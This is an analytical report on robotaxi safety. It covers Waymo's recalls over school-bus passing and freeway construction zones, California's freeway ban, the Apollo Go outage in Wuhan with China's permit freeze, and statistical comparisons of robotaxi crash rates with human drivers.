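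NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, traces the fault to a combination of an old feature and a new one. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path, endangering the bus's passengers.

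Waymo's first known case dates from 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes, and on 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall on 2 December, after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

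Waymo repaired the cars before it declared the defect. That is the right order for safety, but by the time Waymo filed the recall, others had already begun to dispute the repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more illegal passes in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day until it could be sure its cars would obey the law. In a letter quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district called the updates "clearly not working as intended". Waymo believed the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

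Some of the cars in the November cases may still have had the old software, because the update took 12 days to reach every car. That explanation is less plausible for later cases. The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, is examining two incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, when all the recalled cars had been running the new software for eight weeks. The second incident involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

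NHTSA announced its recall query on 9 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's had documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

NHTSA is also asking what caused the incidents that followed the fix, and the original fault may not be the cause. Waymo had defined the defect narrowly, as the car moving off because its software wrongly determines that it is blocking someone. A car that fails to detect the stop arm would pass the bus because of a different fault, though a parent at the bus stop would see no difference. The December 2025 recall could have fixed exactly the defect Waymo described without preventing this second one.

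Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the fix before releasing it, so if the original fault survived, the company's testing missed it. If the later passes had new causes, Waymo viewed the problem too narrowly. That would be less damaging to the company, but it would still mean that officials took "fixed" to cover more than Waymo had repaired.

In Waymo's defence, these events are rare. When NHTSA began its investigation, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and nobody has published how many times the cars stopped correctly for school buses. The comparison with human drivers may well be fair, but it concerns Waymo's overall safety, not whether this repair worked.

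### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025. The rides went first to customers who had volunteered to try new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). California's regulators were relaxed about the company's growth then, and nine days later the DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could operate. That area had previously covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mostly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, which reported the expansion.

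Waymo's freeway problems began earlier than most news coverage suggested. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. The cars failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps, drove past them and entered pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had taken corrective measures, including making the cars better aware of closures.

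Those measures did not prevent another failure on 18 May, when seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo concluded that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For example, a car might have driven through the cones to avoid something in its own lane.

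One passenger, Elliot Slade, posted a video from the Bay Area that week and wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" and that police chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its public statement said the company was working to "integrate recent technical learnings" into its software but mentioned no particular incident. Only the recall filing in June revealed that seven cars had made the same kind of mistake on one day. Waymo described the defect as "an area of improvement" in a statement carried in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*.

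The first version of that filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July explained that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote assistance staff could do more for a car that had strayed into a construction zone. Every affected car had the update by 29 June.

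In the filing, Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that freeway rides resumed in late July. Neither source explains the gap, but the company may have driven without public passengers in between. Officials were still granting Waymo's requests that summer. On 14 August the CPUC (2026) approved one of its filings under the rules for paid driverless service.

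The software fix worked for at most about two months of public rides. Waymo's November recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers, and three more on 9 November. The June filing had described 13 incursions between 11 April and 18 May. That is at least 13 in 38 days before the fix and at least 11 in 40 days after it.

These totals do not prove that the fix was useless. Waymo has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period, the fleet had grown by the autumn, and the restrictions in April would have held down the earlier count. The two recalls also define the fault slightly differently. Even so, the number of cars entering closed lanes gave little sign that the June recall had ended the problem.

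The freeway ban followed two incidents in the Bay Area. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. It tried to overtake them, moving briefly onto the hard shoulder before they blocked it. A driver filmed the attempt, and the video spread widely online.

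June's update was meant to improve how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway probably did not meet that condition, in which case the fix was again too narrow for the problem.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until the *San Francisco Business Times* first reported it on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which he said had happened despite a restriction and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. Waymo then also stopped its freeway service in other states.

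### How the DMV could ban freeways and nothing else

In 2023 the DMV had no penalty milder than the full suspension it imposed on Cruise. Rules it proposed in 2025 and adopted on 28 April 2026 let it impose narrower penalties. In November it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter, and left the rest in force.

The option to ban only freeway driving made the order much easier to issue. A full suspension would have stopped a service that was already providing over a million rides a month in California a year earlier, because of a fault that occurred only on freeways. If a regulator can only impose a full suspension, it has reason to hesitate, and a company can reasonably guess that it will, so a lighter penalty is a more credible threat.

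The 2026 rules also require companies to report system failures and hard braking, in addition to cars stranded in traffic. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The California DMV is phasing in some of these provisions over several months, so the state should know more about Waymo's fleet in 2027 than it did during the events described here.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Popa says this requires providing enough evidence, but the DMV has not announced a deadline or pass mark. The order also bans driverless testing on the state's freeways, which will make the evidence awkward to gather. Waymo could use simulations, closed courses, cars with a safety driver, or freeways in other states, where it stopped driving voluntarily.

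None of these options quite reproduces a full driverless fleet on California roads. The autumn's faults occurred 11 times in 40 days among thousands of cars. A few dozen test cars could drive for weeks without encountering the same circumstances, so a clean record from them would be weak evidence that Waymo had fixed the fault. The DMV will therefore have to rely heavily on Waymo's explanation of the cause and on tests that recreate it.

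### Power cuts, floods and hand signals

Waymo's other failures came in conditions that its cars rarely encounter. When the power went out in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. So many signals failed at once that requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo promised an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less delay.

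Remote assistance works well when one car in a thousand needs help, but much less well when hundreds have the same problem. Seven cars had driven through the cones on one day, so there is reason for some caution about the June freeway remedy, which also gave remote staff a larger role.

The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio, Texas, in which a car on a high-speed road did not stop completely for floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car may detect a flooded lane it cannot cross and slow down without stopping. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all the affected cars. NHTSA accepted the recall but noted that the filing contained no permanent remedy, and told Waymo to submit an amended filing.

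The temporary measure keeps cars away from floods but does not make them better at handling one. Rivers noted that Waymo took the same approach to freeways in November. The precaution is sensible, and it is honest because the company is not claiming an ability it lacks, but it also reduces service. If a storm arrives faster than forecast, a car may still encounter floodwater despite the weather limits.

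According to Claims Journal, the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would usually assume that the officer's instruction still applied if a lorry passed between them. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, the same day another of its cars tried to overtake the patrol cars on Interstate 280.

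### Testing Waymo's replies

Waymo has responded to the freeway ban mainly by saying that nobody was hurt, that it filed the recalls voluntarily, and that it is cooperating with the authorities.

Waymo said that the closed-lane events covered by the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, and no one has reported otherwise. But 11 events without a collision are weak evidence that the next one would be safe. If each incursion had a one in ten chance of ending in a collision, which would be far too high a risk around people working on foot, there would still be about a 31% chance of 11 in a row without one. The DMV was entitled to act on the danger without waiting for an injury.

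The claim is also narrow. The hand-signal recall that Waymo filed the same day did follow a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Neither collision happened on a freeway, so Waymo's statement is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to describe the company's whole year.

The recalls were voluntary in that no agency ordered them, but the word gives Waymo slightly too much credit, because a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has a legal duty to report it to NHTSA. The school-bus recall also came nearly two months after NHTSA had opened an investigation, and the closed-lane recall came eight days after the DMV's order took effect. The June recall is better evidence of initiative, because Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways by then, and its own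 Safety Board had asked for more data before deciding that the fault was a defect.

Cooperation is the strongest of the three. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the formal report five days later. Its recall filings give dates, numbers of cars and causes that reflect badly on the company, and they disclose the April events in Phoenix, which had attracted little notice. Cruise's first written reports to the same agency left out the most serious fact about its crash. On the available evidence, Waymo has been far more open with regulators than Cruise was. It has been noticeably less open with the public than with regulators, as its vague statement in May shows.

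Waymo seems to have been less cautious in November, however. It had restricted freeway driving the day after the incursions of 18 May, but after the Burlingame incursion on 5 November, its cars were still using freeways on the 9th, when three more entered closed lanes. Waymo may have thought that a narrower response would be enough. If so, the three incidents showed that it wasn't, and the DMV acted two days later.

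### What a second failure does to a regulator's trust

When a robotaxi first drives into roadworks, the regulator learns of a problem with the car. If it happens again after a declared fix, the regulator also has reason to question the company's ability to find a cause, test a repair and judge when the repair is good enough. This is more worrying because the DMV and NHTSA cannot routinely rerun Waymo's software tests themselves.

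The difference between May and November fits this account well. The cars made a similar mistake both times, and nobody reported an injury in either case. In the summer, Waymo returned to freeways after installing its update, and its recall filing mentions no regulator's approval for the return. In November, the DMV took over that decision and asked for evidence first. NHTSA's approach to school buses changed in a similar way, as it first investigated how the cars behaved and then investigated the remedy.

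The tougher response may have had other causes. The DMV had gained the power to impose partial restrictions only three weeks before 18 May, and some of the new rules had yet to take effect. The incident on Interstate 280 involved the highway patrol directly, and a popular video of it was circulating. NHTSA had announced its school-bus query two days before the order. Any of these could have made the DMV act sooner. But Groveman presented the recurrence as the agency's main reason, and the failed correction is the clearest difference between the two episodes.

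The DMV's loss of trust was also specific, because it treated the incursions as a failure of competence in one setting. It let Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets and did not accuse the company of hiding anything, as it had accused Cruise. The Austin school district came closer to questioning Waymo's honesty, because the district was still recording illegal passes while Waymo was telling it that the cars were fixed.

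Waymo could protect itself better by claiming less. If it announced "we have fixed one cause of this behaviour" instead of "we have fixed school buses", the statement would still be true if a second cause were found, and officials would have a better idea of the remaining risk. However, a regulator who hears that other causes may exist could reasonably keep the cars off the road until the company has looked for them.

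Some authorities outside California are still undecided about robotaxis in general. In Washington, D.C., a council vote ended in a 3–3 tie. This is weak evidence about trust in Waymo, because legislators can oppose a service for reasons unrelated to its safety record.

The next substantial evidence is likely to come from the two open cases. If the DMV lets Waymo back onto freeways, it will have to explain what persuaded it. NHTSA's query should show independently whether the school-bus repair worked. If the agency finds that the repair failed, it can press Waymo for another recall, and Waymo would then be asking officials to accept a second fix for the same fault.

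## Case report: the Wuhan outage and China's freeze on new permits

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Chinese regulators then reportedly refused new permits to every robotaxi company in the country for about three months, and officials explained very little. California's regulators, by contrast, acted against Cruise and Waymo separately and gave public reasons each time. By August Apollo Go was carrying passengers in parts of Wuhan again, although neither Baidu nor the authorities had told the public what went wrong.

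### The evening of 31 March

*Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that people began calling Wuhan's traffic emergency line at 8:57 p.m. about Apollo Go cars stuck in the middle of the road. In a notice the next day, police reported no casualties and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause.

The notice did not say how many cars had stopped. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Reuters cited the video in a report that The Express Tribune ran as *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), the Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If both figures are right, roughly one car in ten stopped.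 Nobody has explained why those cars stopped and the others didn't, or said how many of the others were on the road at the time.

Passengers could still open the doors, but this was little help on an elevated ring road with lorries passing on both sides. A man surnamed Lu spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road. His calls from the rear-seat screen cut off automatically. When he phoned customer service, they promised to send a specialist, who had not arrived almost an hour later. He called the police, who got him off the road at about 11 p.m. A woman surnamed Zhou waited an hour and a half for Apollo Go's staff before traffic police who were passing by rescued her. The company still charged her the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

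Other riders had less trouble. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeated one rider's account of an SOS call that got through within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the rider got out and left.

Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary cars. It was therefore partly luck that nobody was hurt.

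### Why one fault stopped so many cars

The hundred cars that stopped that evening must have had a fault in common, perhaps in the driving software, in Baidu's servers, or in the communication link between the cars and the servers. If each of 1,000 cars had independently had a one in a thousand chance of stalling that night, about one would have stalled, and the chance of a hundred stalling would have been negligible.

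Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link was the most likely cause. A car that loses the link may still detect everything on the road, but it cannot reach remote assistance, so the operator has to decide in advance what the car should do. If the operator programs every car to stop when it loses the link, one failure can halt all the cars that depend on it.

The riders' accounts partly support this theory. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice message in Lu's car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu also told Wang that the car pulled off the main carriageway only once the SOS system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and was waiting for help. But the screen in front of FintecDaily's rider reported a fault in the driving system, and Zhou's car had been giving warnings for more than ten minutes before it stopped. These automated messages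 are too general to establish the cause.

Stopping is defensible for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can steer round it and staff can reach it fairly quickly. But *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) cites the Chinese technology site 36Kr for the objection that stopping endangers a city's traffic when dozens of cars do it at once. The stationary cars block several roads, and the queues can delay the people coming to clear them. Requests for help can also overwhelm the remote staff, as in the San Francisco power cut.

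On a fast elevated road, even one car stopped in its lane is dangerous. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. To do that without outside help, a car must find a safe spot using its own sensors and maps. Pulling over isn't always right, as the Cruise crash showed, so an operator has to prepare its cars to choose well between stopping in the lane and pulling over when nobody is available to advise them.

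### From one city to a national freeze

Apollo Go's first public messages were contradictory. Its customer service told Wang's outlet, Jiemian, that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it told others that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city, which turned out to be true. On 2 April, according to FintecDaily, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that an investigation was under way and that the authorities would publish its findings. Cheng (2026) noted in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* that Apollo Go had still issued no formal public response on 3 April.

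On 14 April, departments of the industry, public security and transport ministries held a meeting on robotaxi testing and told local governments to inspect their programmes and correct any problems. The ministries also planned to evaluate the technology's safety and maturity at national, local and company level, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The official account, CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), referred only to "recent safety events", which may have included the Zhuzhou crash of December 2025. It did not name Baidu or Wuhan, or announce a freeze.

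Bloomberg reported the freeze on 29 April, in an article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said China had stopped issuing permits for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human to intervene. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. The same people said the Wuhan outage had alarmed the authorities and led to the April meeting, which officials from the pilot cities attended.

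The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. The ministries did not answer questions from either news agency, so the freeze, though well reported, has not been officially confirmed.

Safety may not have been the only motive for the freeze. Bloomberg wrote that Beijing was also weighing public resentment over jobs lost to AI. Regulators had paused approvals once before, for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

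### Permits and cars return

The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits allowed Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, to run road tests in Shenzhen. Momenta announced the permit on 21 July, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026), which added that Shenzhen had recently revised its rules and was strongly supporting fully driverless tests.

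The conditions for resumption are mostly unknown. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the new permits covered tests but not commercial service without a safety driver, and that each city still had to make its own safety assessment. The authorities do not appear to have published what the national review found, what evidence companies had to provide, or whether Baidu faced stricter terms than its competitors.

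In early July, Wuhan residents started posting pictures of Apollo Go cars driving in the city, some with safety drivers. But on 9 July most of the fleet was still under covers in remote car parks, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. By 3 August people could order rides in the Jingkai, Caidian and Hanyang districts, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported.

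FintecDaily described a tentative return to outlying areas, away from the busiest commercial streets. Riders in Jingkai completed trips, while some in Caidian placed orders but waited a long time without getting a car. Limiting a service to easier roads after a failure is sensible, and the DMV's freeway order placed a similar limit on Waymo. In Wuhan, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the city imposed the limits or Baidu chose them.

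### What Baidu and the authorities have disclosed

The police's preliminary finding of 1 April is still the only official one on the cause. Bloomberg reported in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed any details. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not explained the outage, five months after the transport bureau promised to publish its findings. No explanation seems to have followed since. The July commentary in 凤凰网 states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, but gives no source.

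Baidu has continued to make general claims about safety. On 17 November its chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in Shenzhen that robotaxis were about ten times safer than human drivers. The day before, Baidu had reported 34 million kilometres of autonomous driving in three months and "an excellent safety record" in its quarterly results, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The article does not mention Wuhan or give the basis for Li's comparison. Even if Li is right about crashes, a low crash rate does not rule out an outage that strands a hundred people at once.

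On 18 August Apollo Go updated the risk warning in its booking app's terms of service, which now describes the technology as still in testing. The warning lists network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks, which customers accept by ordering a ride. Riders therefore know that another outage is possible, but not how likely it is or what Baidu has changed to prevent one.

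Officials thus restored permission to operate without a public explanation. They may have seen a full technical account in private and had good reason to be satisfied. They may also have had other priorities, since Bloomberg read the new permits as a sign that Beijing was again putting its technological competition with the United States first. It is unclear from the resumption alone which reason mattered more, so it is weak evidence that Baidu had regained the regulators' trust. The DMV, by contrast, had published its conditions for Cruise's return.

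### The August safety standard

On 4 August the industry ministry released a mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 4 vehicles and Level 3 vehicles, in which a human driver must be ready to take over. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout a product's life and test their systems in simulation, in field trials and on the road, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the systems must also be as safe as human drivers.

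Neither article connects the standard with Wuhan. The Straits Times mentions it alongside global rules that a UN agency adopted in June 2026 and a fatal 2025 crash involving a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode. The outage is also unlikely to have prompted the standard, given the timing. The ministry had published a draft in February, and the consultation closed on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

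The commentary in 凤凰网 does draw a connection. It reports that the version submitted for approval, completed on 16 June, requires a car to cope using its own on-board system when communications are unreliable or remote assistance fails. It argues that Apollo Go must prove it can do this before it can win back the city's trust. The requirement addresses the kind of failure Zhu suspected. Officials had 11 weeks after the outage to add or strengthen it, but it is unclear whether they did, because the requirement may already have been in the February draft.

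Separately, China's legislature began considering amendments to the road traffic law on 25 August. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences that occur while a car is driving itself. A company that blamed something other than the automated system would have to prove it, FintecDaily reported.

### What the freeze cost Baidu's competitors

Pony.ai and WeRide had no part in the Wuhan outage, and both said in April that their existing services were running normally. If Bloomberg's account is right, neither could expand in China. Shares in both companies fell by about 2% after the report, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. Pony.ai said in April that its preparations in Changsha were going to plan, but it did not receive test permits there until 30 November (Monika, 2026, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*). The company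 had not given a target date, so the freeze may explain only part of the wait.

The damage was also limited to growth inside China. WeRide's revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 73% to $51.0 million as its overseas business grew, according to AutoTechInsight's *WeRide reports 73% rise in H1 2026 revenue*. Baidu began road tests in London with Uber and Lyft in late July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time as Baidu's Apollo Go begins* (2026), while Baidu's customers in Wuhan still couldn't order a ride.

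The cause of the outage has not been disclosed, so it is unclear whether holding back the whole industry was fair. If the cars stopped because they relied too heavily on a remote connection, competitors' cars might have had the same weakness, and a general review was justified. If Baidu made a mistake specific to its own servers, the freeze penalised companies that had avoided that mistake. Regulators may know the cause, but passengers in Shenzhen or Guangzhou do not, so they cannot judge whether the outage is a reason to distrust the robotaxis in their own city.

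A national freeze also weakens a company's incentive to be safer than its competitors. In China, a company with a good record could lose months of growth because of a competitor's fault, whereas Waymo kept its permits and customers when the DMV suspended Cruise. A freeze does give every company a reason to want its competitors' cars to be safe, but a company can do little about that if nobody tells it what went wrong.

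### Why the case is a poor guide to public opinion

Little of this evidence concerns what the Chinese public thinks of robotaxis. Reuters described renewed discussion of robotaxi safety on social media, but stranded passengers have more reason to post than people who had an uneventful ride, and platforms may remove some criticism. The earlier protests in Wuhan were mainly about jobs, so they don't show how much people trusted the cars' safety before the outage. Share prices reflect what investors expect from regulators as well as customers.

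Passenger numbers in Wuhan would not settle the matter either. The public could not order rides there from April until August, and since then a shortage of cars in Caidian has kept some willing customers from travelling. Completed trips in Jingkai show that some people were still willing to ride, but only surveys from before and after 31 March, preferably in both Wuhan and another city with robotaxis, could show how many people were unwilling.

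## What crash records show and what companies withhold

The failures in Wuhan, San Francisco and Austin made news because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to robotaxi crash rates. Without knowing how often the cars crash, nobody can judge whether people trust them too much or too little. Of the American operators, Waymo has by far the longest driverless record and publishes the most about it.

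### Waymo's crashes against human drivers

Waymo publishes safety data online, which by late 2026 covered 271.3 million miles driven through the end of June with nobody at the wheel. The company compares the crashes it reported to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same counties. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

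At human drivers' crash rate, cars driving that distance would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with an expected 1,024, and about 80 in which an airbag went off, compared with an expected 437. Both totals are 82% lower than expected.

The difference varies a lot by type of crash:

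| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary, after an initial crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining crashes. A careful car among ordinary drivers would likely have about this share, because even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind. A car that brakes unexpectedly would too, and the totals don't distinguish between the two.

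Chance affects the estimate for serious crashes most, because there were only three. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the same method gives a range of 79% to 85%.

The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. An earlier paper from the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Robotaxis seem to have less of an advantage in minor collisions. Since June 2025, Waymo's safety page has focused on the most severe outcomes, and data on minor ones is available only in the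 downloadable files, according to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025). Severe crashes matter more, but this choice also emphasizes Waymo's most favorable results.

These comparisons can also easily make robotaxis look worse than they are. If two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead overstates the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers' by a factor of about 1.7.

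### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo says anyone can check it. The data files list the NHTSA report number of every crash, and NHTSA can fine a company that reports late, incompletely or falsely. These safeguards make the crash data credible, but they do less to verify the mileage, which Waymo supplies itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among recorded crashes, and its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with Waymo's. This supports the pattern in the table, but not the size of the overall reduction.

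The human benchmark is the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger deciding between a Waymo and an Uber would rather know how the car compares with a sober professional. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the miles driven by sober drivers or, across a wide range of crashes, by taxi drivers. Both points are reasonable, but they don't give the passenger that comparison. To match Waymo, a group of careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes.

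Under-reporting affects the comparison more than chance does. People often don't call the police after a small crash, while Waymo has to report nearly everything. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities and that its error bars don't include this uncertainty. It doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that set off airbags, which if anything favours the human drivers.

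Waymo used the same correction in September 2026 when it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries and called the data "unequivocal". The 841 is the difference between expected and actual injury crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction, the difference is about 510. That would still be many people, but "unequivocal" is too strong a word for an estimate that falls by nearly 40% when one assumption changes.

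Finally, Waymo's cars may have driven in easier conditions than the human drivers they are compared with. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to analysts, the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most and by excluding human freeway crashes. The adjustment can't account for time of day, because the human mileage comes as an annual average. The cities in the data also get hardly any snow.

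The page therefore gives a passenger on a dry street in Phoenix good reason to trust the car. It has no comparable figure for freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little and where California has banned it.

Earlier research used insurance claims to avoid the problem with police records. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted claims that other people made against Waymo's cars. Over 3.8 million miles, there were 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers from the same postcodes, and no injury claims. A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles and added a stricter benchmark of newer cars with modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer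 cars. Old vehicles therefore explain little of the gap, but the study couldn't exclude drunk drivers from the human benchmarks.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so a company's cars can drive a very long way without anyone learning much about their death rate.

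A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−rN), which drops to 5% when *rN* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the death rate after *N* miles without a death is therefore about 3/*N*. That bound equals the human rate when *N* is 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles.

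Waymo passed 250 million miles in the spring of 2026. At the 4 million miles a week it reported earlier that year, it would have reached roughly 360 million by early December. But the 3/*N* rule only works if nobody has died, and Waymo's page doesn't show whether anyone has, because it combines deaths and serious injuries in one category. That category contains about three crashes, and any or none of them could have been fatal. There could be other fatal crashes too, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

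Each death raises the bound:

| Deaths in the record | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to bring the bound to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 646 million |

Even the top row would only show that Waymo is probably no worse than human drivers. Waymo would need to drive 500 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is half theirs. The human figure is also only a rough match because it covers the whole country, including rural roads and freeways. It counts each death once, however many vehicles crashed, so it would be harsh to count a death in full against Waymo because one of its cars was among those hit.

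Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but the study can't reveal kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause, such as one where the car drives on with a pedestrian underneath.

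### What companies have to report

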